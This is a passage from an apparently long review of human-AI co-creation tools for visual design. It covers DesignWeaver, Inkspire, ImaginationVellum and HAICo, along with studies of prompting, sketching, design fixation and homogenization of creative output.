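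The study also provides little evidence about people who do not know what they want. David had stated his wishes in some detail, so participants mainly had to put them into words the image model could use, which tests the instruction gap. Researchers could study the intentionality gap by asking people to design a chair for their own home.

### Did people expect too much?

Tao and colleagues conclude that the more detailed prompts raised people's expectations beyond what DALL-E 3 could deliver, which sometimes led to frustration. One participant said the client wanted a curved back, but the later images had straight ones. Another changed a cultural tag and saw little difference. Five of the 27 participants said that choosing too many tags confused them.

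Higher expectations are a plausible explanation, but the survey does not really support it. The researchers infer them because DesignWeaver users were no more satisfied with their images, despite writing richer prompts and producing more novel chairs. They did not ask participants what they expected before the images appeared. Participants did rate afterwards how well the images matched their expectations, and DesignWeaver's average was slightly higher than the baseline's (5.63 to 5.44, not significant). If expectations had risen faster than image quality, DesignWeaver's rating should have been lower than the baseline's.

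The baseline prompt box frustrated people too, and nine of its 25 users complained that their images stopped improving however much they changed the prompt. The paper attributes one complaint about colours to DesignWeaver users, but its appendix places the participant who made it in the baseline group.

Equal satisfaction could also mean that the images suited the client about equally well, which is roughly what the experts found. Each participant also used only one of the two tools. If Tohidi and colleagues are right that people are generous to a design they see on its own, this may have hidden a real difference in satisfaction.

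A palette will probably still disappoint users, because every tag looks like something the model can do, but a picture cannot show some of them. One DesignWeaver prompt asked for "energy-efficient production" and "scratch-resistant surfaces". The designers in the interviews would have explained what was realistic, but DesignWeaver gives novices the designers' vocabulary without this advice. It could mark the tags that describe something visible and keep the others as notes for whoever builds the chair.

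### What the image models of 2026 change

Image models follow prompts much better than they did when the study took place. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional raters used a ten-point scale to score how closely images matched their prompts. GPT Image 1, which OpenAI released after DALL-E 3, received 5.48, and GPT Image 2 received 8.96. Human ratings are more useful here than the older automatic tests. According to *LLaDA-Image* (2026), two of these tests, GenEval and DPG-Bench, are nearly saturated and can rank models quite differently from people.

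The curved back would therefore probably cause less trouble now, but image models still often miss exact requirements. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 deliberately difficult prompts with conditions that a program can check, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. The best image model, Nano Banana Pro, met every condition in 23.9% of the tasks it was scored on, and in 17.1% of those involving quantity and precision. One DesignWeaver participant specified a chair 18 inches wide and 16 inches deep. A current model would draw a convincing chair, but the user still could not rely on it to have those proportions.

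Hu and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts for another image model, GPT-Image-2.5, while keeping the original conditions. The image model's score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%, but its score on spatial tasks fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. A second rewriting model made almost no difference overall. So some of an image model's apparent weakness comes from how the prompt is written, and software can fix that without the user learning any design terms. GPT-6 Astra, which draws by writing code, scored higher still at 40.5%, though its pictures were less attractive.

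Better rewriting would remove the need for a palette to help with wording. A palette would still help David decide whether he prefers a curved back or a straight one, which a rewriter can't determine for him.

People may also ask for more as models improve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) cites research showing that users adapt their prompts to better models. If someone can rely on getting a curved back, they may start to care about the exact curve. Researchers could test this by repeating the study with a 2026 model and asking people, before each image appears, how closely they expect it to match what they want.

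### One palette, many chairs

All 27 DesignWeaver users began with dimensions and tags that one model had drawn from one brief, which could make their chairs resemble one another. The study's diversity score does not rule this out, because it almost certainly compares only each participant's own images. The paper does not say so explicitly, but Tao and colleagues calculated similarity "across iterations", and their statistics are consistent with one score per person. If two people designed the same oak, steel and wicker chairs, both would score well.

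The experts' ratings are slight evidence against the worry, because the experts would probably not have rated a set of near-identical chairs as more novel. The baseline chairs may also have been alike, because all 25 baseline users relied heavily on the wording of the same brief. The researchers could settle which group's chairs were more alike by comparing the final chairs between participants, using images they already have.

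Even the finding that each person's images became more varied may not apply to similar tools. *Brief2Design* (2026), which also helps people build prompts from a brief, found no significant difference in image diversity, though it had only seven or eight pairs of results to compare. In *Expandora* (2025), eight people produced more varied prompts and images with a similar image tool, but they rated it no higher than the baseline on the Creativity Support Index. They explained that it helped them explore ideas but not narrow them down.

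Studies of other AI tools show that different people's work can become very similar. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) examined 73 websites that graduate students had made with Lovable, a tool that builds a site from a description. Each student worked for a different real business, and the grading rewarded original designs that avoided "generic AI aesthetics". Even so, 64 of the sites fell into six recognisable styles, though other reasonable settings for the analysis gave between three and twelve groups. Students whose sites stood out were no more satisfied with them than the other students were with theirs, so people may not notice when their own work resembles other people's.

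The study had no comparison group of sites made without AI, and websites had been growing more alike long before 2026. Still, Boussioux and colleagues offer a useful explanation, that the tool fills in whatever the user leaves open. A palette could reduce sameness by getting people to make more of these choices themselves, or increase it if they all choose from the same few tags.

Randomized experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026), 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote advertisements for a camera, either alone or with a chatbot. The chatbot's own drafts were very similar to one another, and many stories began with "I woke up". People's revisions restored much of the variety, but by most measures the texts written with AI were still more alike than those written without it.

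The researchers had promised half the participants a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for quality. Among participants who had the chatbot, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied texts, though the difference was significant only for the advertisements. They kept using the chatbot but copied less of its text. Participants with more experience of AI relied on the chatbot more and produced more similar work. How similar people's work is therefore depends partly on what they are trying to achieve, and a designer who has to stand out may use a palette differently from a student who has to satisfy David.

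Whether work becomes more alike also depends on what one compares. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* analyses 61,565 programs that people submitted to data-science competitions between 2019 and mid-2026. The code became more alike in form, without a comparable loss of variety in what it did. These competitions reward solutions that beat everyone else's, and the study did not assign anyone to use AI. By analogy, chairs described in the same few terms could still be quite different, which is another reason to compare the images as well as the prompts.

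In *Seeing the Hivemind*, Khan and Wester (2026) argue that tools such as Luminate only let people explore ideas a model already tends to produce. Their tool samples 12 answers to a prompt and marks the region where they cluster on a map. A slider then pushes new text away from that region. In computer tests, this made outputs 85% to 167% more diverse. Of the 16 people who tried it, 11 said they would use its strongest setting for several tasks, compared with three for ordinary outputs. A palette could do something similar by marking the tags that the model suggests to almost everyone.

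A simpler remedy is to give different people different suggestions. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, writers who received story ideas from AI wrote stories that were more alike. Their similarity scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than those of stories written without AI, which averaged about 90. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the experiment with ideas generated by AI in a range of personas. With 97 stories, it found no significant increase in similarity, and the estimates suggested a slight decrease. For DesignWeaver, this would mean starting each user with a different selection of dimensions, so that the 27 proposals David receives might differ in more than their upholstery.

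## Inkspire and ImaginationVellum: sketching as a way to find the goal

DesignWeaver's tags name features that people can already see in a picture. People can draw a shape even when they have no word for it, and many design researchers think that drawing also helps designers work out what they want. Inkspire and ImaginationVellum, both from 2025, are attempts to bring this benefit to image generators.

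### What a sketch does that a sentence does not

Suppose someone wants a reading lamp with a curved stem. That description sounds complete, but it doesn't specify how the stem curves. To draw the stem, the person has to decide where the line starts and ends, and may then notice that the lamp would tip over or has no switch. The sketch still leaves the material, colour and exact size undecided. Its loose lines can also give the person a new idea, as when two strokes meant as a lampshade look like tulip petals.

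In *What Does Drawing Reveal about Thinking?*, the psychologist Barbara Tversky describes designing as a cycle in which designers put an idea on paper, inspect it, perhaps reinterpret it, and draw again. Their sketches also hold more than they could keep in mind at once. She adds that drawings show how people think of things rather than how things look. Young children everywhere draw a person as a head with arms and legs, although they can see that people have bodies. By the same reasoning, a designer's sketch contains only the parts the designer has thought of so far, so it can reveal gaps in the idea.

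The most direct evidence that sketching changes goals comes from a study of one architect. Suwa, Gero and Purcell (2000), in *Unexpected discoveries and S-invention of design requirements*, filmed him for 45 minutes as he sketched a museum, then had him report what he had been thinking. He paid attention to something in his drawings 608 times, and in 173 of these he noticed a feature he had not intended. After such a discovery he was somewhat more likely to set a new requirement for the museum, and new requirements tended to lead to more discoveries, though these links appeared in about half of the session. Setting a new requirement clearly involves forming a goal, but the study followed a single expert and did not compare sketching with writing or simply thinking.

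Beginners might be worse at seeing new things in a drawing. In *Constructive Perception*, Suwa and Tversky (2003) gave 48 people four ambiguous drawings and asked for as many interpretations as possible in four minutes each. Professional designers averaged 48.6 interpretations across the four drawings, design students 49.2, and cognitive science students 29.0. In an earlier study, professionals had done better than everyone else, but this time design students matched them and office workers did much better than before, so years of practice may not be necessary. However, participants were reinterpreting other people's drawings, which is easier to start than making one's own.

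Researchers also disagree about how much sketching helps. *Designing with sketches* (2016) describes apparent contradictions in the findings. *Rethinking sketching education practices* reports that it is hard to restructure a design entirely in one's head and that sketching can help, but that experienced designers benefit more.

### Inkspire: from a pen stroke to a picture and back

For *Inkspire*, Lin, Kittur and colleagues (2025), at Carnegie Mellon University and the Toyota Research Institute, spent a day with seven designers from a large car company. The designers found prompting unnatural and preferred to start with a line or a silhouette. Their briefs were often abstract, such as a vehicle that conveys protectiveness, and image generators produced generic pictures from such words. The pictures also looked "too complete", so the designers felt they could only accept them or throw them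 away.

Inkspire first helps the user turn an abstract brief into concrete ideas. The user enters a subject, such as "car", and a quality, such as "protective". The language model GPT-4 briefly describes the principles of car design, then uses that description to list ten objects from nature, architecture or fashion that convey protectiveness. The list might include a tortoise, an armadillo and a bunker. If the user chooses "tortoise" and asks again, the new suggestions could include a tank, a backpack or a treasure chest. These suggestions do not depend on what the user has drawn.

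The user then starts to sketch, and Inkspire generates a new picture after every stroke. It uses the image generator Stable Diffusion with ControlNet, an additional neural network that makes the picture follow a drawing. ControlNet copes badly with unfinished sketches, so Inkspire begins with a low guidance value and raises it with the number of strokes *n*:

$$G(n) = 7 - 4 \times 0.5^{\,n/3}$$

The value is 3 before the first stroke, 5 after three strokes and 6 after six, and it approaches 7 as the drawing fills up. Early lines therefore guide the design loosely, and the sketch gains more control as it becomes more detailed. Inkspire keeps the same starting noise from one picture to the next, so a new stroke changes the design without replacing it. A "remix" button changes the noise for users who want something different.

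Inkspire next turns the picture back into faint guide lines, which it calls a scaffold, and places them under the user's drawing like an image seen through tracing paper. It calculates them as

$$\text{Scaffold} = \text{Boundary}(\text{Seg}(D)) \cap \text{SoftEdge}(D)$$

*D* is the generated design. Seg(*D*) segments the picture into meaningful regions, such as a lamp's shade, stem and base, and Boundary draws the lines where those regions meet. SoftEdge(*D*) finds edges throughout the picture and gives them varying thickness, like pencil lines. The symbol ∩ means the scaffold keeps only the pixels that appear in both the boundary lines and the soft edges.

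A wicker lampshade shows why Inkspire needs both edge detection and segmentation. Edge detection alone would draw every strand of the wicker. Segmentation treats the shade as one region, so its boundaries leave out the weave but don't look sketched. The overlap between the two is a pencil-like outline of the shade. The scaffold would also lose a decorative seam in the middle of the shade, since no region ends there.

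The user can trace a guide line to keep it or draw a different one to change the direction of the next picture. In Lin and colleagues' example, a car designer likes the bold curve of the windscreen in the scaffold and loosely traces it into his own sketch.

Lowering the fidelity is meant to reduce design fixation. Earlier studies found that people stay closer to polished pictures than to rough sketches, and a photorealistic picture of a lamp includes a brass finish and warm light before the user has considered either. The scaffold removes these details and looks unfinished. But it keeps the silhouette and proportions, so people could become more attached to the shape even as they become less attached to the surface details. The finished picture also stays visible in a panel on the same screen.

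### Twelve people design a lamp and a chair

Lin and colleagues tested Inkspire with six professional designers and six people they call novices. Everyone used both Inkspire and a baseline with a prompt box, a sketching canvas and ControlNet. The baseline had no analogies or scaffold, and it generated a picture only when the user pressed a button. Participants designed a lamp on the theme of serenity and a chair on the theme of fluidity, which left them plenty to decide.

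| Average per participant | Baseline | Inkspire |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration (1–7) | 3.83 | 5.83 |
| Inspiration (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.92 |
| Control over the AI (1–7) | 4.17 | 5.58 |
| Partnership with the AI (1–7) | 3.42 | 5.83 |
| Credit for the design (1–7) | 3.67 | 5.25 |
| Quality of own final design (1–7) | 4.58 | 5.92 (not significant) |
| Pen strokes | 59.8 | 17.3 |
| Seconds between strokes | 4.4 | 13.8 |
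| Similarity of prompts | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The tools did not differ significantly in engagement, expressiveness, transparency, or whether the results were worth the effort. There was also no significant difference in participants' sense of harmony with the AI or of owning the design, although the paper's discussion says that people felt more ownership. Participants rated quality themselves, with no blind judges.

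The logs show that people using the baseline usually completed a drawing before generating anything, then made small changes to the prompt. One person changed "serenity lamp" to "serenity lamp with clear glass and black base". With Inkspire, the same person tried silk, a river and a waterfall as inspirations for a fluid chair. Inkspire users drew a stroke or two, looked at the result and paused. One explained that the scaffold showed where the design was, "so I could tell where I'd like to move it next". Another valued how the AI interpreted a sketch differently from what they had meant.

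These remarks describe people forming a goal as they go. But the study does not show how much sketching contributed, because participants could sketch with both tools. The gain in exploration must come from the analogies, the automatic pictures, the scaffold or some combination of them. The analogies, which are words rather than sketches, are a strong candidate. They also explain much of the drop in prompt similarity, since swapping "silk" for "waterfall" changes a prompt more than adding a black base. Lin and colleagues suggest testing Inkspire without the scaffold, which would show whether the guide lines matter.

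People also drew less than a third as many strokes with Inkspire. Lin and colleagues interpret this as easy, fluid experimentation, and participants did rate strokes as taking less effort. But in the theory of sketching, designers discover things by looking again at lines they drew themselves. With Inkspire, the image generator does much of the drawing and also supplies the new interpretation. That may be just as useful, but the research on architects does not show this.

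Lin and colleagues note that Inkspire's users still developed one design at a time, whereas working on several produced better results in the banner-ad experiment by Dow and colleagues. They also expect Inkspire to suit early exploration better than later stages, when a designer already has a clear idea.

### ImaginationVellum: the canvas as the prompt

ImaginationVellum (Marquardt, Roseway and colleagues, 2025), built at Microsoft Research, is a large canvas on which users can draw, type, and place photographs or generated pictures. They can select any of these items as input for a new picture. The canvas lets people keep several ideas in view, and the system uses the arrangement of those ideas as an instruction.

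Short pieces of text on the canvas, called intent tags, influence the pictures generated near them. A global tag applies everywhere. A local tag has a weight *w* in the prompt that falls with the distance *d* between the tag and the new picture:

$$w = 1.3\left(1 - \frac{d}{d_{\max}}\right)$$

Here *d*ₘₐₓ is the distance at which the tag stops having any effect. The researchers set the maximum weight at 1.3 because higher values could distort the pictures. By default, each picture uses the two nearest local tags.

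In one example, the global tag is "retro chair" and the local tags are "fluffy, rounded" on one side and "blocky, sharp, spikes" on the other. The user draws a line from the first local tag to the second, and chairs appear at intervals along it, gradually changing from soft to spiky. If *d*ₘₐₓ is the distance between the tags, then for a chair one-fifth of the way along, "fluffy, rounded" has a weight of 1.04 and "blocky, sharp, spikes" has a weight of 0.26. Someone who doesn't know how soft a chair should be can look along the row and choose, but they still have to think of the words at either end.

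Marquardt and colleagues call these lines generative strokes. Other versions of the stroke use distance differently. One starts from an existing picture and makes small changes close to it and larger ones farther away. Another produces rough sketches near the picture and more finished illustrations farther away. A third transforms the selected picture according to the tags the stroke passes. Before the user generates anything, arrows from the tags to the cursor show which tags will affect the result, and thicker arrows mean more weight.

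Users can also change a picture by drawing on it. For example, a user can turn a photograph of a room into a sketch, draw a new window on it and ask for a new version. In another example, the user lays a picture of a plant over a photograph of a building to get a hybrid. The first result loses the plant's shape, so the user combines the pictures again. ImaginationVellum normally returns sketches because rough pictures encourage people to add to them, which is much the same reason Inkspire makes scaffolds. It also records every step, so users can replay the session, branch off from an earlier moment, or point to a picture to see which items went into it.

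The researchers describe ImaginationVellum as a technology probe, a working prototype for learning how people respond to an idea and what else they might want. They tried it with six people from a large organisation, all of whom had used generative AI. Four were design or art professionals, and the other two had limited drawing skills. In each one-hour session, an experimenter sat beside the participant and led them through the features for 30 to 45 minutes, and then the participant worked on something of their own.

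Such a study can show that people understand the tools and can reveal problems, such as the system failing to interpret a kitchen floor plan as a floor plan. All six participants valued steering pictures with sketches and said they had more control than with text. But they were comparing the experience with their memories of other software, so the study cannot show that they actually had more control, produced better ideas or became clearer about what they wanted.

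Comments from one artist in the study suggest that sketching suits people who already have something in mind, which casts doubt on using it to find a goal. The canvas put the artist in a frame of mind to "draw a thing and have it follow that", so it was more frustrating when the output missed the point of a sketch. The artist found a prompt box more suitable when they had no idea what something would look like and just wanted the model to make it, and asked for a separate prompt box to start from.

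### Do users need to be able to draw?

One of the two people with limited drawing skills enjoyed ImaginationVellum "because I can't draw and it's making things for me", but this does not show that her drawings guided the result. Inkspire's study is even less informative about beginners, because its "novices" had moderate drawing experience and only lacked regular practice in designing products. They rated their confidence in drawing at 4.17 out of 7, compared with 6.00 for the professionals. Lin and colleagues also do not report the two groups' results separately.

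In *Is High Sketching Proficiency Still an Advantage?*, Islas Munoz, Lozano Robledo and Novoa Munoz (2025) studied drawing skill by having six people each design a small self-driving car with a commercial tool that turns sketches into renders. Only one had training in vehicle sketching. Three of the five untrained participants largely lost their original intention, and most features of their final cars came from the AI. The other two kept theirs, as did the trained designer. One of the two drew less well, and her final car had the same faulty proportions as her first sketch. A weak sketch can therefore cause problems whether the AI follows it loosely or closely.

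The researchers conclude that drawing skill helps designers keep control. This is plausible, but the trained designer was one of the researchers, and the paper's examples suggest that first-year students lost their intention while fourth-year students kept it. General design experience, rather than drawing skill, could explain the difference.

*SketchFlex* (2025) requires less drawing skill. People mark out rough regions and describe what belongs in each, and the software suggests prompts that fit the sketch and refines the shapes. Its study compared this with a text-only generator and a simpler region tool. Ten of the 12 participants had no formal training in painting or only basic skills, so the study comes closer to testing beginners than Inkspire's does. Participants gave overall ratings for usefulness, flexibility, controllability and engagement. These ratings can show whether beginners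 manage to place a tree where they want it, but not whether sketching helped them decide to include one.

### Forming a goal or conveying one

The most useful comparison of sketching with text is *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley, 2026). Nine design students had 20 minutes per task to invent mascots for apps, such as an app for hikers. They looked for inspiration with an AI tool and drew their own ideas on paper. They gave the AI text in one task, only sketches in another, and sketches with short tags in a third.

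Sketching alone made it harder for students to tell the AI what they wanted. The estimated probability that they felt less able to express the direction they wanted to explore was 95%, and the probability that they felt less able to define its scope was 98%. They also enjoyed sketch-only input less and rated it lower for exploration. Adding tags removed most of the difficulty in expressing themselves. The students produced 68 ideas with sketches, 55 with text and 54 with sketches and tags, but the estimated probability that sketching increased the number was only 74%. Two experts who didn't know which input had led to which idea found no reliable difference in quality. Ideas from sketches with tags were probably slightly less original than those from text.

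All nine students could draw on a tablet, yet they generally preferred text. Several used text for first explorations and wanted sketching for later refinements. One said prompts made it easier to "break through blocks". Some already had a goal in mind when they turned to the AI but had some difficulty conveying it, and kept redrawing and regenerating until the picture matched.

The two studies made different comparisons, so these results don't necessarily contradict Inkspire's high scores for exploration. Both conditions in the Inkspire study allowed sketching, and Inkspire's users always had words to accompany their sketches. In the mascot study, the sketch-only version gave the AI no words from the student. One student drew a snail, and the AI turned it into a two-legged creature with a horn. The tool also used an old version of Stable Diffusion, and a model that recognises what a sketch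 shows might have kept the snail.

Deliberately rough pictures also had a drawback in the mascot study. When students used sketch input, a hidden instruction kept the AI's drawings unfinished so that students would build on them. The researchers did not reveal this until the end, and some students thought the roughness was a technical fault. The instruction did not apply to text input, so students may have preferred text partly because of how the pictures looked.

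The case for using a pen is stronger when people know what they want to change. In *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations* (Park, George and colleagues, 2026), 30 designers and design students revised pictures using text, pen marks or both. Pen marks made requests to move or resize things clearer, faster and less mentally demanding. Text remained effective for materials and overall style, and participants rated the combination highest. Someone who draws an arrow to move a chair to the window has already decided where the chair should go, so the arrow closes an instruction gap.

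The same precision can be a drawback early in a project. A user who draws a chair in the middle of the page has chosen a viewpoint and a position, perhaps only because the page was blank, and ControlNet will follow those lines. In the Inkspire study, baseline users put about 60 strokes into a drawing, and Lin and colleagues suspect this effort made them reluctant to abandon it. Low guidance for the first strokes and ImaginationVellum's variations at a distance should both help, but neither study tested whether people changed their layouts more often as a result.

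The architect's discoveries remain the best evidence that sketching helps people form goals, and he made them with only a pen and tracing paper. None of these studies of AI tools had people sketch on paper for a few minutes before writing an ordinary prompt. That baseline would be easy to add and would show whether the benefit comes from the drawing or from the software that interprets it.

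## HAICo: choosing among ideas before any image is made

An image generator can turn a vague wish into a finished picture before the user has considered other ideas. Someone who wants a poster urging students to use their phones less may get a picture of students putting their phones away, then spend half an hour improving it. With HAICo, short for human-AI co-creation, the user looks through nine ideas for the poster before any image is made, then picks one, edits one or adds another.

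The extra step is worthwhile only if early pictures narrow people's thinking. Several experiments have tested this since 2024, with mixed results.

### Sixty people and one small robot

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, gave 60 people 20 minutes to sketch on paper as many ideas as they could for the avatar of a kind, caring and intelligent chatbot. The participants had some experience of visual design, but few had worked in the industry. They all saw the same example, a cute robot with 14 distinctive features. Twenty people had no other source of ideas, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney.

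Two raters who did not know the purpose of the experiment counted the robot's features in each sketch. The fixation score *F* is the share that reappeared:

$$F = \frac{\text{features repeated from the example}}{14}$$

The researchers estimated with a statistical model that a typical sketch repeated about 3.3 of the 14 features when people had no tool, 4.6 with Google Images and 4.9 with Midjourney. The estimated probability that a tool increased copying was 98% for Google Images and close to 100% for Midjourney. The difference between the two tools is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. The experiment is good evidence that looking for pictures increased fixation, but little evidence that AI pictures increased it more than ordinary ones did.

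The paper also reports, on weaker evidence, that Midjourney's users had fewer, less varied and less original ideas. The estimated probability of a real drop was 76% for the number of ideas and 86% for their variety. The drop in number disappeared once the researchers allowed for the time people had spent away from their sketches. Originality very probably fell, but only by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

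The participants' prompts help explain the copying. They averaged 3.5 words, and 57% contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox". One person began with "kind loving caring robot", which combines three words from the brief with the example. Of the 468 pictures Midjourney returned, 206 showed humanoid robots. The more of the example's features these pictures had, the more the next sketch tended to have (a correlation of 0.56). The pictures may not fully explain this link, because someone who is already thinking of robots will both request and draw them.

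Some people moved away from the robot but fixated on something else. One typed "goddess" and drew three women's faces that closely resembled Midjourney's. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this *fixation displacement*. Their score could not detect it, because a woman's face shares few features with a robot. *Behavioral differentiation during the AIGC image generation waiting period*, a later experiment, measures it better by having experts compare each design with both the original example and an AI picture.

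### Later experiments disagree about originality

In *GenAI and Search Tools in Design Education*, Xia, Qi and Jin (2026) ran a similar comparison with 45 industrial design students and got a different result. The students designed a wooden toy to exercise older people's minds, using no tool, the image-sharing site Pinterest, or Midjourney. Ten experts rated the drawings without knowing who had used what. They rated the Midjourney group's toys the most original, but also the least usable and the hardest to make. They rated the no-tool group's toys the least original.

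The tasks differed in ways that could account for this. Xia and colleagues gave students 160 minutes to produce one drawing, so they had more time to spend on prompts than people who had 20 minutes to produce many. They also did not give students an example to copy at the start. Even so, the students who used Midjourney showed signs of fixation, trying few prompts and relying heavily on single pictures.

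Other recent results are mixed. In *Stimulating or constraining creativity?*, novice product designers had more ideas, and more varied and original ones, with traditional methods than with generative AI, although they found the AI tools engaging. Lin (2026), in *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation*, had 32 design students brainstorm both with and without AI. Experts thought the students framed the problem better with AI, but rated their work without it as more innovative.

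*Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for innovation. Thirty-six people designed advertisements for a research group with and without AI. Five members of the research group and 155 volunteers judged the AI-assisted advertisements more creative and unconventional, but no more useful.

Originality and fixation can also rise together. Ge and Hou (2025), in *The effects of generative AI model type and visual stimuli type*, compared students who described pictures to ChatGPT with students who gave Midjourney an image to work from. On a seven-point scale, experts rated the ChatGPT group's ideas more original (3.69 versus 2.81), but also judged that those ideas repeated more from the AI's pictures (3.84 versus 3.00). High originality scores therefore don't show that a person explored widely.

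### An interrupting cow

If finished pictures anchor people too early, an interface can delay showing them. *MAIA* (2026), a system for people who commission art, proposes showing no pictures until the client has worked out in words what they want. Its users wanted pictures at once, and one asked "only text?" An interface can also make its output less finished. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues gave six designers text that was broken up, delayed or deliberately ambiguous. Some picked keywords out of the fragments or used the delay to think, and found this liberating, while others found it just a hindrance.

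HAICo takes a middle course by showing short descriptions with small, rough pictures. Wen, Phung and colleagues present it in *Exploration vs. Fixation* and base it on the Geneplore model, a psychological theory that divides creative thinking into two processes. People first generate loose ideas without much regard to a goal, then explore what those ideas could be good for. HAICo has a mode for each process. Divergent mode produces ideas, and Convergent mode refines a picture made from one of them. Users can switch between the two at any time.

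In the paper's main example, a user asks for a picture that will get students to spend less time on their phones. The language model GPT-5 first reduces this request to one sentence, the core idea. It then follows instructions for *associative thinking*, which means linking concepts that seem unrelated. It must identify the core idea's deeper purpose, look for parallels in other subjects, and choose real, specific examples. Suggested sources include mythology, historical events, physics and internet memes. The model must return nine ideas, with no more than two from the same category.

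One of the nine is "Interrupting Cow", after the knock-knock joke in which the cow moos before the other person can finish the question. The poster could interrupt people's scrolling the way the cow interrupts the joke. Each idea appears on a card with a title, a small picture, category labels and a short, chatty explanation of the connection. Users who don't know the joke can hover over the card for background.

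HAICo produces the nine small pictures as one image and cuts it up, which is quicker and cheaper than making them separately. In a test on 100 real brainstorming requests, HAICo took an average of 33.5 seconds to produce the full set of cards. Wen and colleagues kept the pictures rough because users need them only to tell the ideas apart.

The user clicks the cow card and gets a full-size poster with an explanation of how it fits the task. After refining it twice, the user returns to the cards and notices one about a Japanese forest-bathing path. This gives the user the idea of another landscape, so the user writes a new card called "Yosemite Tunnel View" and makes a poster from that. The user can also edit any card, or ask for nine more ideas in a direction the user chooses.

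The cards are meant to go beyond the dimensions in Luminate and DesignWeaver, which, according to *FocusGen* (2026), help designers explore "known unknowns" but do not raise perspectives they never thought to look for. The cow, for example, is far removed from any dimension of phone posters. But HAICo still starts from the user's sentence, so it will give nine more poster ideas to a user who should be asking whether posters change anyone's habits.

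### From "more lively" to a menu

People often sense that something is wrong with a generated image but can't say what they want changed. Wen and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a model to make a street scene "more lively". If the model uses brighter colours, the user realises only then that this is not what they meant. If it changes the time of day instead, the result seems about right, so the user accepts it and never considers adding small groups of people. The first case shows an instruction gap, while the second is closer to an intentionality gap, because the user had no clear picture of a lively street to compare the result with.

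HAICo's Convergent mode offers interpretations before it changes the picture. Suppose the user of the cow poster writes "Change the students in the back to doing something more fun." The system then works in four steps:

1. GPT-5 writes a prompt that could recreate the current poster.
2. It finds the parts of that prompt that the request affects and replaces them with named parameters, here `back_activity` and `cow_role`.
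3. It fills a menu for each parameter and preselects the option that best matches the request. For the cow, the options include "a friendly mascot", "a playful coach" and "a tour guide".
4. After the user has chosen or typed other values, the system puts them into the prompt and sends it to an image-editing model along with the poster.

The prompt with its parameters is a small computer program. A simplified version, with an invented activity, might look like this:

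```python
def generate(back_activity="playing a board game",
             cow_role="a friendly mascot"):
    return (f"A poster about phones. The students in the back are "
            f"**{back_activity}**. The cow is **{cow_role}**.")
```

The asterisks put the chosen values in bold to indicate which parts the image-editing model should change. The user sees only the two menus, not the code.

One of the menus is about the cow, which the request did not mention. If the students are now enjoying themselves, the cow may need a different role in the image, and the menu prompts the user to decide. For the lively street, menus for colour, time of day and people would show all three interpretations at once.

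On 100 real editing requests, HAICo produced an average of 1.8 menus per request, with four options each. In six cases, the program failed to put some of the options into the prompt. A correct prompt can still produce a wrong picture, and four people in the user study complained that pictures did not always match their selections.

### Twenty-four people make posters

Wen and colleagues compared HAICo with ChatGPT in a within-subjects study of 24 people from a technical university. Participants had 20 minutes with each tool to make posters on two of three topics: spending less time on phones, spending more time outdoors, and looking after one's mind. Both tools used GPT-5 and the same OpenAI image models. When ChatGPT moved to a newer image model halfway through the study, the researchers updated HAICo to match. At the end of each session, participants downloaded the posters they considered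 ready to print.

| Average | ChatGPT | HAICo |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of posters (1–5) | 2.41 | 3.22 |
| Embedding diversity of each person's posters | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Usability (0–100) | 64.24 | 81.25 |
| Distinct ideas explored | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| Refinement prompts per idea | 2.94 | 1.56 |
| Posters ready to print | 2.6 | 2.5 (not significant) |

HAICo also scored higher on all five parts of the Creativity Support Index that the researchers used. The test statistic for novelty shows that no participant's posters scored higher on average with ChatGPT than with HAICo.

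Raters judged usefulness by how well each poster would promote the behaviour, and the HAICo posters were not significantly more useful. The best-rated HAICo poster on the phone topic uses "FREE FOOD!!!" to attract attention, then leads the reader around the page to a message about taking a break from scrolling. It scored 4.8 for novelty, compared with 2.4 for the best-rated ChatGPT poster, but both scored 3.8 for usefulness. Fu and colleagues found the same split between novelty and usefulness in their advertisements.

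Five people rated the posters without knowing which tool had produced them, but four of the five had also taken part in the study. Each of those four had made less than 5% of the posters, so favouring their own work would have had little effect. A bigger concern is that they had used HAICo and might recognise the kind of idea it suggests. That could have raised their scores if they liked HAICo, or lowered them if they had seen similar cards and found the idea less surprising. The raters agreed only moderately with one another.

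The novelty scores are also better evidence about the posters than about the people who made them, because raters judged how surprising the idea was and GPT-5 had supplied many of the ideas. As in Ge and Hou's experiment, people can produce an unusual result by borrowing heavily.

Behaviour during the sessions gives better evidence of exploration, but its cause is unclear. The cards may have led people to consider more ideas, and HAICo's tabs may have helped by letting them develop several ideas in parallel and return to old ones. Most participants looked at other ideas while waiting for a picture. Nine said ChatGPT's single conversation made earlier ideas hard to find again. The study compared two complete systems, so it cannot show how much each feature contributed.

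The lower number of refinement prompts with HAICo is also ambiguous. Multiplying the averages in the table suggests about six refinements per session with ChatGPT and four or five with HAICo. Eleven people said that HAICo's menus made refinement easier or gave them more control, and ten found ChatGPT's changes unpredictable. But both sessions lasted 20 minutes, so people who explored more ideas had less time to refine each one.

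Participants changed at least one preselected option in 74.8% of refinements. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that people's requests only partly captured what they wanted, and that the menus helped them recognise something better. Seven of the 24 participants said the menus suggested directions they would not have considered. One asked for Mexican-style art, saw "Aztec" on the menu and chose it. But the preselected option was supposed to be the best match for the request, so frequent changes could also mean that GPT-5 often guessed wrong. Asking people why they changed each option would separate the two explanations.

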